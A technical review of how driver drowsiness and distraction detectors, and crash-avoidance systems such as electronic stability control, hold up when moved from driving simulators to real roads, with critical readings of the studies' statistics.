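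The most common label for sleepiness is the driver's own rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which Åkerstedt and Gillberg published in 1990. European Union rules on drowsiness warnings also use it.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Alert, from extremely (1) down to fairly (4) |
| 5 | In between, neither alert nor sleepy |
| 6 | First signs of sleepiness |
| 7 | Sleepy, but staying awake is still easy |
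| 8 | Sleepy, and staying awake takes some effort |
| 9 | Very sleepy and struggling to stay awake |

Periago and colleagues asked for a sleepiness rating every five minutes and ended the drive when it reached 8. They later considered letting drivers reach 9, since there is no risk of a real crash in a simulator.

Observers can rate drivers' sleepiness instead. In Iowa, one trained observer watched live video of the driver's face and gave a score from 0 to 4. On real roads, the observers can sit in the car, as they did in *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving* (Anund, Fors and colleagues, 2013), which tried separate scores for the driver's behaviour and for the driving itself.

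Brain and eye signals give a third kind of label. The Karolinska drowsiness score is a percentage that analysts assign based on signs of sleepiness in these signals. *Driver impairment at night and its relation to physiological sleepiness* (2008) compared the score with the driving of 19 people in a moving-base simulator. At scores of 20 percent or higher, drivers weaved more and their blinks changed, and at 30 percent or higher they were more likely to leave the lane. A simpler measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are closed.

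These labels do not always agree. In *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025) analysed four sets of recordings. External labels were far more likely than drivers' own ratings to count somebody as drowsy, with an odds ratio of 12. Breathing also varied with the cause of tiredness, speeding up after physical exercise but slowing when a monotonous drive had made people drowsy. However, the two sets with external labels used exercise and monotony to tire people, while the two with self-ratings used lost sleep and mental tasks, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the cause.

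### The same drivers on the road and in the simulator

In the Swedish study *Sleepy driving on the real road and in the simulator* (Hallvig, Anund and colleagues, 2013), 10 people drove by day and by night, both on a real road and on a copy of it in a moving-base simulator. They were sleepier in the simulator, according to their own ratings and their brain and eye signals, but night driving affected these measures similarly in both places.

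Their driving matched less well between the simulator and the road. On the road at night, people slowed down and moved to the left in the lane. They did neither in the simulator, where night driving increased weaving more than it did on the road. Hallvig and colleagues advise great caution in generalising from simulators to real driving.

*Simulator validation with respect to driver sleepiness and subjective experiences* (Fors, Ahlström and Anund, 2013) compared 18 drivers on a motorway, alert by day and short of sleep at night, with 16 of the same people in a moving-base simulator. In the simulator, drivers rated themselves sleepier, blinked for longer, looked less at the middle of the road and drove faster. The number of line crossings did not differ significantly, but a comparison with 16 people could easily miss a difference.

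Sleepiness developed similarly over time in the simulator and on the road. According to the project report, blink duration was an exception, but the journal article by Fors, Ahlstrom and Anund lists it among the measures that changed in the same way. The disagreement matters because many detectors rely on blinks. The article also reports that the difference in sleepiness between simulator and road was larger by day than by night. Drivers who are supposed to be alert are thus already somewhat sleepy in a simulator, so a detector trained there learns to classify mild sleepiness as alertness.

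Drivers found the simulator more boring and found it harder to stay alert there. Unlike some other studies, Davenne and colleagues, cited in the Indonesian study, found little difference in self-rated sleepiness between simulated and real driving, although the driving itself differed.

### Detecting sleepiness from lane position

The standard measure of weaving is the standard deviation of lane position. Koopmans, Doll and colleagues, in *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving*, measured it in 24 young men after a normal night and after a night without sleep. The men drove a fixed-base simulator and a real car on a Dutch main road, where an instructor with a second set of controls rode along.

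| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving on a rested morning | 30.1 cm | 21.3 cm |
| Spread between rested drivers | 5.2 cm | 2.3 cm |
| Increase after a night without sleep | 10.0 cm (33%) | 2.8 cm (13%) |
| Smallest change the test could detect | 6.0 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Average speed after a night without sleep | No significant change | Lower |

An alarm set at 35 cm, halfway between the rested and sleepless averages in the simulator, would almost never sound on the road, where the sleepless men averaged about 24 cm with little spread between drivers. Comparing drivers with their own rested value helps, but not enough, because the halfway point is then an increase of about 17 percent and the average increase on the road was only 13 percent.

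Weaving could still be a useful sign of sleepiness on real roads. The increase was smaller on the road than in the simulator, but weaving also varies less there, so the increase was about 1.7 times the smallest detectable change in both settings. A threshold set from road data might therefore work about as well on the road as the simulator's threshold does in the simulator.

The simulator is less helpful for predicting which drivers will weave. When rested, men who weaved more in the simulator also tended to weave more on the road (a correlation of 0.63), but after a sleepless night the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. The increase in weaving caused by sleep loss did correlate significantly between simulator and road, so the simulator still gives some information about individual drivers.

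A detector can also miss signs of sleepiness that never occurred in its training data. A program trained on the Swedish simulator recordings would not learn that slowing down and drifting to the left can mean sleepiness, and it might even treat the lower speed as a sign of caution. If the car steers itself, its position in the lane no longer gives any information about the driver.

### Detectors that use the eyes

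The Iowa researchers trained three models to distinguish three levels of sleepiness, one on steering and lane position, one on the driver-facing camera and one on both. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest, average accuracy was 94.6 percent for the steering and lane position model and 98.7 percent for each of the other two. A version with only two levels of sleepiness reached 99.6 percent.

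These figures are too optimistic. The researchers cut the drives into three-minute windows that overlapped by two minutes, so each observer rating belongs to several nearly identical windows. The cross-validation seems to have put such windows, or at least windows from the same driver, on both sides of the split. The researchers warn that cross-validated results can look deceptively good, and they also tested the models on two held-out drivers. For those two, the two-level version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.897, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen drowsy window above a randomly chosen alert one about nine times in ten. That is still good, but two drivers are a very small sample.

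The researchers also rescaled each measure by the driver's own average and spread, which they calculated from the recorded drive, including the sleepy hours. A car doesn't have those numbers at the start of a journey and would have to calculate them from earlier trips.

*Eyelid-based driver state classification under simulated and real driving conditions* (2014) used recordings from both simulated and real driving. The researchers used electrodes near the eyes to collect 18 features of blinking from 43 people over 67 hours of driving. Their programs distinguished awake from drowsy drivers with an average detection rate of 82 percent. When they added a medium category, the average rate was 66 percent, which they suspect was lower because of inaccurate self-ratings. Neither percentage measures how well a detector trained only in a simulator would work on the road.

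In *Vigilance Estimation Using a Wearable EOG Device in Real Driving Environment* (2019), Zheng, Gao and colleagues used four electrodes on the forehead to record the eye movements of 20 people in a simulator and 10 in a real car. They trained programs on these recordings to predict PERCLOS, which they measured with eye-tracking glasses.

| Training data | Tested on | Correlation with PERCLOS | Typical error (scale 0 to 1) |
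|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | Real car, same person and session | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Simulator | Real car | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The simulator-trained program still partly tracked changes in PERCLOS, but its typical error was over 70 percent larger. A warning with a fixed threshold depends on the level of PERCLOS as well as its trend, so the error matters more than the correlation.

The test was also easier than real driving in some ways. For safety, the ten participants sat in the passenger seat while someone else drove the real car around a university campus at about 30 km/h. Six of them had also taken part in the simulator experiment, so the program may have been trained on their data. The electrodes and the glasses both measured the eyes, so the result shows that one instrument can predict the other, but it is weaker evidence that either detects sleepiness.

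Eye signals also differ between the road and the simulator. *Driving Reality vs Simulator* (2024) trained a network to tell from one second of eye signals whether a person was driving on a road or in a simulator. The network was right 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for always answering "simulator". A detector trained on sleepy drivers from a simulator and alert drivers from the road is therefore likely to learn the difference between the two settings.

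### Heart, skin and breathing

Sensors in a seat belt, steering wheel or watch can record heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, even when the car is driving itself. In *DrowsyDG-Phys*, Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether a detector that uses these signals still works on data from an experiment it wasn't trained on. They trained on three of four data sets and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each had been the test set once. For comparison, they also trained on 60 percent of the people in one data set and tested on the other 40 percent.

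| Data set | People | Cause of sleepiness | Label | Always giving the commoner answer | New method, unseen data set | New method, unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDCE | 60 | Cabin temperature and carbon dioxide | KSS | 50% | 79.7% | 85.3% |
| AdVitam | 63 | Less than six hours' sleep | KSS | 51% | 77.6% | 90.0% |
| MCDD | 42 | Mental tasks | KSS | 64% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| LAD | 27 | Monotonous drive | Observers | 76% | 81.8% | 92.7% |
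| Average | | | | 60% | 78.9% | 88.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 78.5 percent for unseen data sets, slightly less than the average of its own results.)

Older methods did badly on unseen data sets. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored 75.6 percent on LAD only because it labeled every sample drowsy and 75.6 percent of them were. The best of the ordinary neural networks averaged 73.5 percent, and the best existing method designed for unseen data reached 76.0 percent.

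The new method adds three rules to the training. A network turns each four-second piece of signal into a list of 128 numbers, oᵢ. One rule then minimises

L = (1/B) Σ ‖oᵢ − μ(yᵢ)‖ − ‖μ(alert) − μ(drowsy)‖

where B is the number of pieces in a batch, yᵢ the label of piece i and μ the average list for each label. This pulls drowsy pieces from different experiments together and pushes them away from alert ones, so that "drowsy" means the same thing in every data set. Another rule shifts each signal by up to one second and requires the network to treat the copy like the original, because nobody falls asleep or wakes up that fast. The last rule ignores pieces whose label looks very unlikely to the network, on the assumption that the person misjudged their own sleepiness.

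Without the three rules, the same network averaged 71.3 percent on unseen data sets. Ignoring doubtful labels alone raised the average to 76.0 percent, and using all three rules raised it to 78.9, so much of the gain came from dealing with unreliable labels. But ignoring doubtful labels could also discard data from people whose bodies really do react unusually.

Several details make the results look better than they should. Wang and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the supposedly unseen data set was highest, which a car maker could not do. They also left out every moment that drivers rated 6 on the KSS, although a real detector would have to judge these borderline cases. In DDCE, each person gave at most five ratings, so all the samples are based on no more than 300 ratings.

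Some of the published numbers also contradict each other. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity (the share of drowsy samples that the detector catches) and specificity (the share of alert samples that it classifies as alert), so it must lie between them. For MCDD as an unseen data set, the paper gives a sensitivity of 62.4 percent and a specificity of 73.7 percent, but an accuracy of 76.3 percent, which is higher than both. Two of the four results for unseen people also have an accuracy outside the possible range. Recalculating every accuracy from the sensitivity and specificity gives averages of about 78 percent for unseen data sets and 86 percent for unseen people, which narrows the gap from about ten points to eight.

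None of the four data sets comes from a real road. Wang, Ayas and colleagues described AdVitam as on-road driving, but the paper that presents those data, *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers*, describes a fixed-base simulator. The 78.5 percent therefore measures transfer from three simulated experiments to a fourth. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that performance in real use is unknown. It is also unknown for the detector in *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which researchers trained on the heart signals of 10 people in one simulator and connected to automatic braking in another, CARLA.

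In a real car, some of the signal would also be lost. Electrodes in a steering wheel lose it whenever the driver's hands leave the wheel, which in a self-driving car is most of the time. When Wang and colleagues simulated signal loss by deleting a quarter of the data, accuracy on LAD fell from 81.8 to 54.8 percent, well below the score for always answering "drowsy".

### False alarms

In the four data sets, between 36 and 76 percent of the samples were drowsy. On real roads the share is much smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. The share of alarms that are correct is

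P = S p / (S p + (1 − C)(1 − p))

where S is the sensitivity, C the specificity and p the share of the time that drivers are drowsy. For a detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 82 percent, roughly the level of the eyelid study, this gives:

| Share of driving time that is drowsy | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 8.5% |

If drivers are drowsy 2 percent of the time, 1,000 minutes of driving include 20 drowsy minutes. A detector that classifies each minute would catch about 16 of them, but it would also raise about 176 false alarms in the other 980. An alert driver would hear about 11 false alarms an hour and would probably switch the system off.

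Nobody knows exactly what share of driving time involves a drowsy driver. The Iowa researchers cite a naturalistic study in which drowsiness played a part in 10.5 percent of severe crashes, but the share of driving time should be lower because sleepy drivers crash more often than alert ones. If sleepiness made a severe crash five times as likely, 10.5 percent of crashes would correspond to about 2.3 percent of driving time.

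If 2 percent of minutes are drowsy, the specificity would have to rise from 82 to 98.3 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. Errors are not independent from one minute to the next, because a person whose blinks are naturally long will look drowsy minute after minute. Waiting for three drowsy minutes in a row before sounding an alarm does not remove that error. If the errors were independent, waiting would reduce false alarms to 0.6 percent of alert minutes, and the detector would still catch 55 percent of drowsy spells lasting three minutes.

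Knowing the time of day and how long the driver has been awake would help more. If a fifth of the people driving at 4 a.m. were drowsy, the same detector would be right in 53 percent of its alarms at that hour. Such shares, like the frequency of hazards, have to be measured in real driving. In the Iowa study, everyone drove at the same hours after a similar time awake, so the model could not learn the effect of either. Fors, Hallvig and colleagues recommend that future field tests collect sleep diaries and sleepiness ratings from the start, which would provide the missing shares of drowsy drivers.

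## Recognising a driver's activity from video

A driver can pick up a phone in a second, whereas sleepiness builds up over minutes. This kind of distraction shows in the driver's hands and posture, so detectors mostly use video from a cabin camera. Researchers record much of the training video in simulators, especially for self-driving cars, in which people may do far more than hold a phone.

### From video to a label

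Software cuts the video into short clips, often three seconds long, and a neural network assigns each clip to one activity on a fixed list, such as drinking or talking on the phone. A common choice is I3D, which takes 64 frames of 224 by 224 pixels from each clip. Its filters span time as well as height and width, so they can respond to movements, such as a hand rising to the face, as well as shapes. Each stage of the network condenses the picture further. The last stage scores every activity, and the clip gets the label of the highest-scoring one.

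Reducing the picture's resolution saves computing time but blurs small objects. If the frame covers 1.5 metres of the cabin, a phone 7 centimetres wide is only about 10 pixels across. By the final stages, the network has reduced the frame to 7 by 7 cells, each about 21 centimetres across, so the phone shares a cell with the hand and the cheek.

### Why the training video comes from a parked car

Prototype self-driving cars still need the driver to watch the road, which a driver reading a newspaper is not doing. Martin, Roitberg and colleagues (2019), in *Drive&Act*, judged this unsafe even on a test track, so they recorded drivers in a simulator. The drivers sat in a real, stationary Audi A3. According to *Supplemental Material to “Drive&Act”* (2019), three screens gave the driver a view of about 200 degrees, and an electric motor simulated the feel of the steering.

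Fifteen people, four of them women, each took part in two sessions. A tablet gave them twelve tasks, such as finding a fact in a newspaper and writing it down. People could choose how to carry out the tasks, but the data still share the weaknesses of other instructed tasks. Five infrared cameras and a Kinect, which records colour, depth and infrared, recorded twelve hours of video in total. An annotator labelled the video with 34 fine-grained activities, from closing a bottle to working on a laptop.

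Some activities are much more common in Drive&Act than others. It has an average of 303 clips per activity, but 2,797 of people sitting still and only 19 of people taking a laptop out of a backpack. The standard test uses different people for each stage, with ten for training, two for validation and three for testing. On this test, I3D's accuracy averaged 63.6 percent across the 34 activities, compared with 2.9 percent for guessing.

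### A simulator-trained network in a real car

Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2023), in *On Transferability of Driver Observation Models from Simulated to Real Environments*, took an I3D network trained on Drive&Act and tested it, without further training, on video recorded in a car that was driving itself. Seven staff from Johannes Kepler University Linz sat at the wheel while the car followed a stored route along a test lane on the campus. A safety driver in the passenger seat could brake with a joystick, and a webcam on the passenger door filmed the person at the wheel. The recordings last about 100 minutes and contain 1,987 clips.

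The researchers chose six activities that Drive&Act also contains and added reading a book, which it does not. They removed the network's other 28 outputs, so it only had to choose among six answers.

| Activity | Accuracy in the simulator | Accuracy in the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Driving or sitting still | 99.0% | 55.8% |
| Using a phone | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| Talking on the phone | 52.9% | 8.5% |
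| Reading a magazine | 73.9% | 20.3% |
| Reading a newspaper | 98.0% | 54.7% |
| Reading a book | – | 69.5% |
| Drinking | 100% | 60.4% |
| Average | 85.7% | 46.6% |

The two averages cover different activities. Without the book, the real-car average is 42.7 percent, so the network lost 43 points on the six activities that both tests share. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues give 14.3 percent as the score for guessing, which assumes seven possible answers. Guessing among six would score 16.7 percent, and the network recognised phone calls less often than that.

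Some of the errors would matter little in a car. For example, the network labelled 39 percent of the magazine clips as newspaper reading. If any kind of reading counted as correct, it would score about 59 percent for magazines and 62 percent for newspapers, not far below its score for books. The book score must already count other reading labels as correct, since the network had no label for books.

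Errors that involve sitting still are more serious. The network labelled 46 percent of the phone calls as sitting still, so a warning system would have treated those drivers as attentive. It mistook another 27 percent for drinking, which also brings a hand to the face. The network labelled 44 percent of the clips of people driving or sitting still as some other activity. At one clip every three seconds, an hour of attentive driving would produce about 530 false labels.

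The figures for each activity are uncertain because only seven people took part. For one participant, the network recognised phone calls better than other phone use, the reverse of the overall result. If half of the variation came from differences between people, the 1,987 clips would be equivalent to about 14 independent ones, according to the formula for correlated samples.

To see which parts of the picture led to each label, Morales-Alvarez and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM. It gives each filter *k* a weight, and then adds up the weighted filter outputs at each position:

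w_k = (1/n) Σ ∂y/∂A_k  V = max(0, Σ w_k A_k)

where y is the score of the chosen activity, A_k the filter's output and n the number of positions in the clip. A large V means that this part of the picture raised the score. In correctly labelled clips, the high values were mostly on the hands and the objects in them. In a correctly labelled phone call, however, they were around the wrist, which suggests that the network had learned an arm position and not what a phone looks like. In some of the failures they lay in the middle of the cabin or outside the window, where the scenery moved in a way that the training video did not contain.

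These maps suggest explanations but don't test them. A direct test would be to cover the window in the same clips and count how many labels became correct.

### Why accuracy fell

Nearly everything changed between the two recordings:

| | Drive&Act | Car in Linz |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Audi A3, standing indoors | Another car, moving |
| Light | Indoor | Changing daylight |
| Camera | Fixed cameras of the simulator | Webcam on the passenger door |
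| People | 15 | 7 others |
| Objects | The simulator's phones, bottles and papers | Different ones |

The experiment yields one number, a loss of 43 points, and no calculation can divide it among five changes that happened together.

The detailed results make some causes less likely. New people alone should not matter much, because Drive&Act's standard test already uses people the network has not seen, though only three. Unfamiliar objects seem to matter less for reading than for phones, since the network did well on books even though it had no category for books.

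Morales-Alvarez and colleagues attribute the many wrong "sitting still" labels to that activity's large share of the training data. This is reasonable, because when a clip fits two activities equally well, a network trained on nine times as many examples of one will rate that one about nine times as likely. But a network that defaulted to the most common training label would correctly label nearly all the clips of people sitting still, and this one missed 44 percent of them. Martin and colleagues also balanced the activities when they trained their own networks, while the Linz paper gives different training settings and does not mention balancing. Dividing each score by the activity's share of the training data would show how much the imbalance matters, without new recordings.

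The experiment lacked a control test in a second stationary simulator with different people, a different car and a different camera. If the network had scored 50 percent there, about 36 of the 43 points lost would come from changes that any new cabin brings, and only 7 from the road. If it had scored 80 percent, about 6 would come from those changes and 37 from the road. A simpler control would be to film the same seven people with the same webcam while the car in Linz was parked indoors. Comparing the parked and moving clips would isolate the effect of movement and daylight.

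Other experiments provide parts of this control. Martin and colleagues trained I3D on one Drive&Act camera and tested it on another. Accuracy fell from between 50 and 73 percent to between 3 and 27 percent, although the car and setting stayed the same. When they switched from the Kinect's colour video to its infrared video, with the camera in the same place, accuracy was 25 percent. Switching from colour to infrared is a bigger change than switching between colour cameras, and the model had to distinguish 34 activities, so the camera probably caused a smaller loss in Linz.

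Networks can also lose accuracy when the type of car or the camera position changes. For *100-Driver*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) filmed 100 people in real vehicles (two saloons, two SUVs and a van) while a safety officer in the car called out which of 22 behaviours to perform. This produced 470,208 still pictures from four camera positions. A network trained and tested on the same camera classified 68 percent of the test pictures correctly, and one trained on the neighbouring camera classified 50 percent of the same pictures correctly. A network trained on saloons was right for 36.2 percent of pictures from SUVs and 5.2 percent from the van, where guessing would give 4.5 percent.

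Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci (2025) come closest to testing a network on a second simulator, in *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System*. They trained a newer video network on one infrared camera of Drive&Act, where it scored 89 percent, and then tested it on another collection, DAD, where it scored 9.9 percent. Their paper presents DAD as evidence about real-world settings, but the Munich university TUM, which recorded it, describes a BMW cockpit in which 31 people played a computer game projected in front of the car (*Driver Anomaly Detection (DAD) Dataset*). The result exaggerates the difference between the two cabins, because DAD's 24 distracting actions do not match Drive&Act's list one for one. Even so, it shows that a network can fail when moved from one simulator to another, so the loss in Linz is weak evidence against simulators in particular.

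### Aligning features with unlabelled video

Video from a new car is easy to record but takes a lot of work to label. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on this video without labels. The network learns to recognise activities from existing labelled video and, at the same time, learns to represent the labelled and unlabelled video in the same way, so that what it learned from the labelled video applies to the new car.

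Wang and colleagues tested five alignment methods for adapting networks from daytime colour images to night-time infrared images. Without adaptation, every network did very poorly at night. The two best methods came close to a network trained on labelled night images and sometimes beat it. The night images came from real driving, but the camera positions were the same as by day, so the test does not show whether alignment works in an unfamiliar cabin.

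Some methods align the two kinds of video through adversarial training. They train a second network to identify a picture's source from the features, and train the first network to produce features that prevent this. *C-DIRA* (Inoshita, 2025) applies this idea without a second data set by sorting the training pictures into groups of similar appearance and treating each group as a separate source. The reported accuracy is stable on groups left out of training. However, all the groups come from one collection by the insurer State Farm, which staged its pictures in cars that a truck pulled through the streets, so nobody in them was driving. The test also did not include a new type of car or camera.

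Alignment can also cause errors when the two sources contain different proportions of activities. About 27 percent of the Drive&Act clips show people sitting still. In ordinary driving on the road, the share might be 95 percent. If a method made the two sets of features match perfectly, the network would label both sets in the same proportions, and at least 68 percent of the road clips would get a wrong label. Developers can reduce the problem by aligning each activity separately, but without labels they have to rely on the network's own predictions about which clips belong together.

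### Learning from several cameras

If several cameras film the same moment, a network can learn which features do not depend on the viewpoint. Contrastive training does this by minimising, for each clip,

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the clip and another clip of the same activity, often from a different camera, the s_k are its similarities to all the other clips in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when clips of the same activity resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. The rule that pulled drowsy samples from different experiments together served the same purpose.

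Bhalla and colleagues combined this training, on three infrared cameras, with alignment to unlabelled colour video. For the alignment, they paired colour clips with infrared clips that seemed to show the same activity and minimised

L = Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ C_ij²

where C_ij is the correlation between feature i in the infrared clip and feature j in the colour clip, and the second sum covers all pairs in which i and j differ. The first term makes each feature behave alike in both kinds of video. The second stops different features from duplicating one another. The table shows the accuracy of their better network.

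| Training video | Colour, same position | Infrared camera behind the driver, not used in training | Second simulator (DAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One infrared camera | 42.0% | 21.7% | 9.9% |
| Three infrared cameras | 37.1% | 38.6% | 9.7% |
| One infrared camera, unlabelled colour | 88.7% | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Three infrared cameras, unlabelled colour | 89.3% | 38.9% | 24.9% |

On Drive&Act, unlabelled colour video closes only the gap between infrared and colour, and extra cameras help only with an unfamiliar viewpoint. Combining them adds less than one point to either result. The combination helps only on DAD, where three quarters of the predicted labels are still wrong.

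The result for colour video is also easier to achieve than it would be in practice, because Drive&Act's cameras ran at the same time and the unlabelled colour video shows the same people doing the same things as the labelled infrared video. Bhalla and colleagues used 70 percent of the clips for training and 15 percent each for validation and testing, and do not say that they kept each person's clips in a single set. When Martin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training set, I3D reached 60.8 percent on the same infrared camera, compared with 89 percent for the newer network. A better network and a different way of averaging may explain part of that gap, and having the same people in the training and test sets may explain the rest. Both of Bhalla and colleagues' test targets were simulators, so the method has not yet been tested in a moving vehicle.

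Celona, Bianco and Napoletano (2026), in *Cross-Camera Distracted Driver Classification Through Feature Disentanglement and Contrastive Learning*, used images of real driving. Their network first estimates how closely an image resembles the view from each training camera. It then strengthens or weakens each feature according to that estimate, to remove the effects of the viewpoint. They trained it on three of the cameras in 100-Driver and tested it on the fourth.

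By day, accuracy on a camera left out of training was 62.5 percent for the one in front of the driver and 11.3 percent for the one at the far right. The front camera lies between two others, so the network could interpolate between their views, while the far-right camera's view was outside the range of its training data. A car maker would do better to train on cameras on either side of the planned position than on many cameras in one area.

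Celona and colleagues also tested the network on three other public collections, each with ten activities. It scored 7.7, 9.9 and 10.5 percent, about the same as random guessing. One of the three comes from a group that also published *Howdrive 3D* (Ezzouhri, Charouh and colleagues), in which some people were driving and others acted out distractions in a parked car.

These scores are much lower than the usual ones, which come from training and testing on the same collection. Dontoh, Ivey and colleagues (2025), in *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques*, report that networks for still pictures improved from about 90 to over 99 percent on standard benchmarks between 2019 and 2024. A fairly simple method reached 94 percent on the State Farm pictures, where the network of Celona and colleagues scored 9.9 percent.

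### Synthetic images and a little real data

Developers can also generate pictures of people in a virtual cabin. The rendering software already has the position of every joint and object, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand, and developers can vary the car, the light and the camera. The network then needs only a small number of real pictures to adjust to how they look.

In *Transfer learning for driver pose estimation*, Sagmeister (2023) trained networks on synthetic cabin images and then on 1 percent of the training pictures in DriPE, a collection of photographs of drivers on real roads. Accuracy was 30.5 percent higher than without the synthetic images. Training first on synthetic pictures of people in general, not in cars, was 8.3 percent less useful. Similarly, in the yellow-light experiment, adding simulator data to data from a few real drivers helped slightly or at least did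 no harm.

This remedy has the most realistic target of these, but it predicts body pose (the positions of the joints), not the person's activity. In Drive&Act, the best network that used only body pose and the cabin layout averaged 47 percent, against 64 percent for I3D, which uses the images. Pose shows that a hand is beside the face but not whether it holds a phone or a bottle, and the network in Linz mistook more than a quarter of phone calls for drinking.

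## Testing assistance systems in a simulator and checking the verdict on the road

Engineers also use simulators to find out whether an assistance system prevents crashes. They switch the system on for some drivers and off for others, stage the same emergency for everyone and compare the outcomes. Once enough cars on the road have the system, the simulator results can be checked against crash records. Few systems have been tested both ways, and electronic stability control is the clearest case.

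### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) monitors the steering wheel, the speed and the car's rotation. When the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring it back on course, often without the driver noticing. For example, if the car begins to spin clockwise, braking the front left wheel counteracts the rotation.

In *An empirical study of the effectiveness of electronic stability control system*, Papelis, Watson and Brown (2010) tested ESC with 120 drivers on the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa. According to WardsAuto, half drove a simulated Ford Expedition, a large SUV, and half a simulated Oldsmobile Intrigue, a saloon car. Half of the drivers had ESC switched on. Every driver faced three situations: a car that backed out of a driveway and forced a fast lane change, a strong crosswind, and a tight bend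 on a country road.

Watson, Papelis and Ahmad (2006), in *Design of Simulator Scenarios to Study Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control Systems*, describe the main difficulty as creating test events that were identical for every driver, still came as a surprise, and brought most drivers to the edge of losing control. They also discuss what should count as losing control, which is harder to judge than whether a car has hit something.

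Drivers lost control in 5 percent of cases with ESC and in 30 percent without it. If all participants completed all three situations, that is about 9 of 180 drives with ESC and 54 of 180 without it. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The first reports, in 2004, gave slightly different numbers. WardsAuto counted 123 drivers and Radio Iowa's *Simulator studies electronic driving control* (2004) counted 120, but both reported that 34 percent more drivers kept control with ESC. *University of Iowa Automotive Safety Study Finds 34% More Drivers Maintain Control* (2004), a press release in The Auto Channel, adds that the system cut the risk of losing control by as much as 88 percent. The two percentages describe the same result. If 28 of 100 drivers lose control without ESC, an 88 percent cut leaves about 3, so the number who keep control rises from 72 to 97, or by 34 percent.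 The final figures work out to an 83 percent cut, with 36 percent more drivers keeping control. Excluding a few participants or slightly changing the definition of lost control could account for the difference.

The study's funding is a reason for caution. Bosch and Continental Teves, the two largest suppliers of ESC, formed a coalition in 2003 to promote the technology. The coalition paid for the experiment, and the two simulated vehicles carried the companies' systems. But government analysts who studied crash records also found large benefits.

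### What the crash records add

Sivinski (2011), in *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, compared American car models just before and after ESC became standard on them. For each type of crash, Sivinski compared the number of vehicles involved with the number in a control group of crashes that ESC could hardly affect, such as those at low speed. The middle column of the table gives the results for police-reported crashes of cars and light trucks combined.

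| Type of crash | Reduction with ESC | Share that would have to begin with a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 7% |
| Single-vehicle | 50% | 60% |
| Multi-vehicle | 0% | 0% |
| Rollover as the first event | 67% | 80% |
| Side impact with a fixed object | 71% | 85% |

The last column is a calculation that links these results to the simulator. ESC can prevent a crash only if the driver would otherwise have lost control. If a share *q* of crashes begin that way, and ESC prevents 83 percent of those losses of control, then

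reduction in crashes = 0.83 × q

Nobody measured the shares in the table, though they look plausible because most rollovers begin with a skid and most collisions between vehicles do not. For any reduction between 0 and 83 percent, some value of *q* would make the simulator and the crash records agree. Papelis and colleagues write that their result matches several studies of real crashes and strongly supports the use of simulators. The results do match in direction, but the match in size is weak evidence because it is so easy to achieve.

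The experimenters also chose how severe the emergencies were. In a weaker crosswind, hardly anyone would have lost control with or without ESC, and in a much stronger one nearly everybody would have. The 30 percent figure therefore applies to the staged events, while a crash rate also depends on how often drivers get into trouble in ordinary traffic.

Webb (2025) estimates a smaller benefit in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, which compares vehicles in police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 across 122 models that had switched from no ESC to standard ESC. About 12 of every 1,000 crashed vehicles without ESC had rolled over as the first event in a single-vehicle crash, compared with 5 of every 1,000 with ESC. After adjusting for speed and vehicle type, Webb puts the reduction in this risk at 47.7 percent (confidence interval 16 to 67 percent).

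Webb also mistakenly reports that the odds of such a rollover were 51.6 percent lower with ESC. The odds ratio was 0.516, so the odds were 48.4 percent lower. The estimates leave out more than half of the vehicles, because their speeds were not recorded. The comparison group was all other crashes, and ESC prevents some of those too, so the estimates slightly understate the reduction in rollovers.

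By 2004, researchers in Sweden, Germany and Japan had already linked ESC to 30 to 35 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes, according to the press release. The simulator experiment therefore confirmed a benefit that people had good reason to expect, rather than predicting it. It also examined closely how drivers keep or lose control.

### A tyre that loses its tread

The results of a study of tyre failures on the same simulator held up less well when other researchers later checked them against real vehicles. The study also measured loss of control, but it did not test an assistance system.

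After a series of tread failures on Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers, the US road-safety regulator wanted to know how drivers react when a tyre sheds its tread. Ranney, Heydinger and colleagues (*Investigation of Driver Reactions to Tread Separation Scenarios*, 2003) had 108 people drive a simulated SUV at about 120 km/h on a straight motorway. The tread came off a rear tyre twice. Before the first failure, drivers thought they were there to judge the simulator's realism. Before the second, the researchers told them a tyre would probably fail and gave half of them instructions on what to do.

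The researchers built three versions of the SUV with different understeer gradients, which measure how much further a driver has to turn the wheel to stay on the same curve as the sideways force increases. A car with a large positive gradient tends to run wide, which is fairly safe, while one with a negative gradient turns more sharply than the driver intends and can spin.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
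|---|---|---|---|
| Understeer gradient, normal tyres | 4.7°/g | 3.4°/g | 2.4°/g |
| Gradient in a right turn after the left rear tread is lost | 1.1°/g | 0.1°/g | −1.2°/g |
| Steering-wheel angle that causes a spin at 97 km/h | 26° | 20° | 15° |
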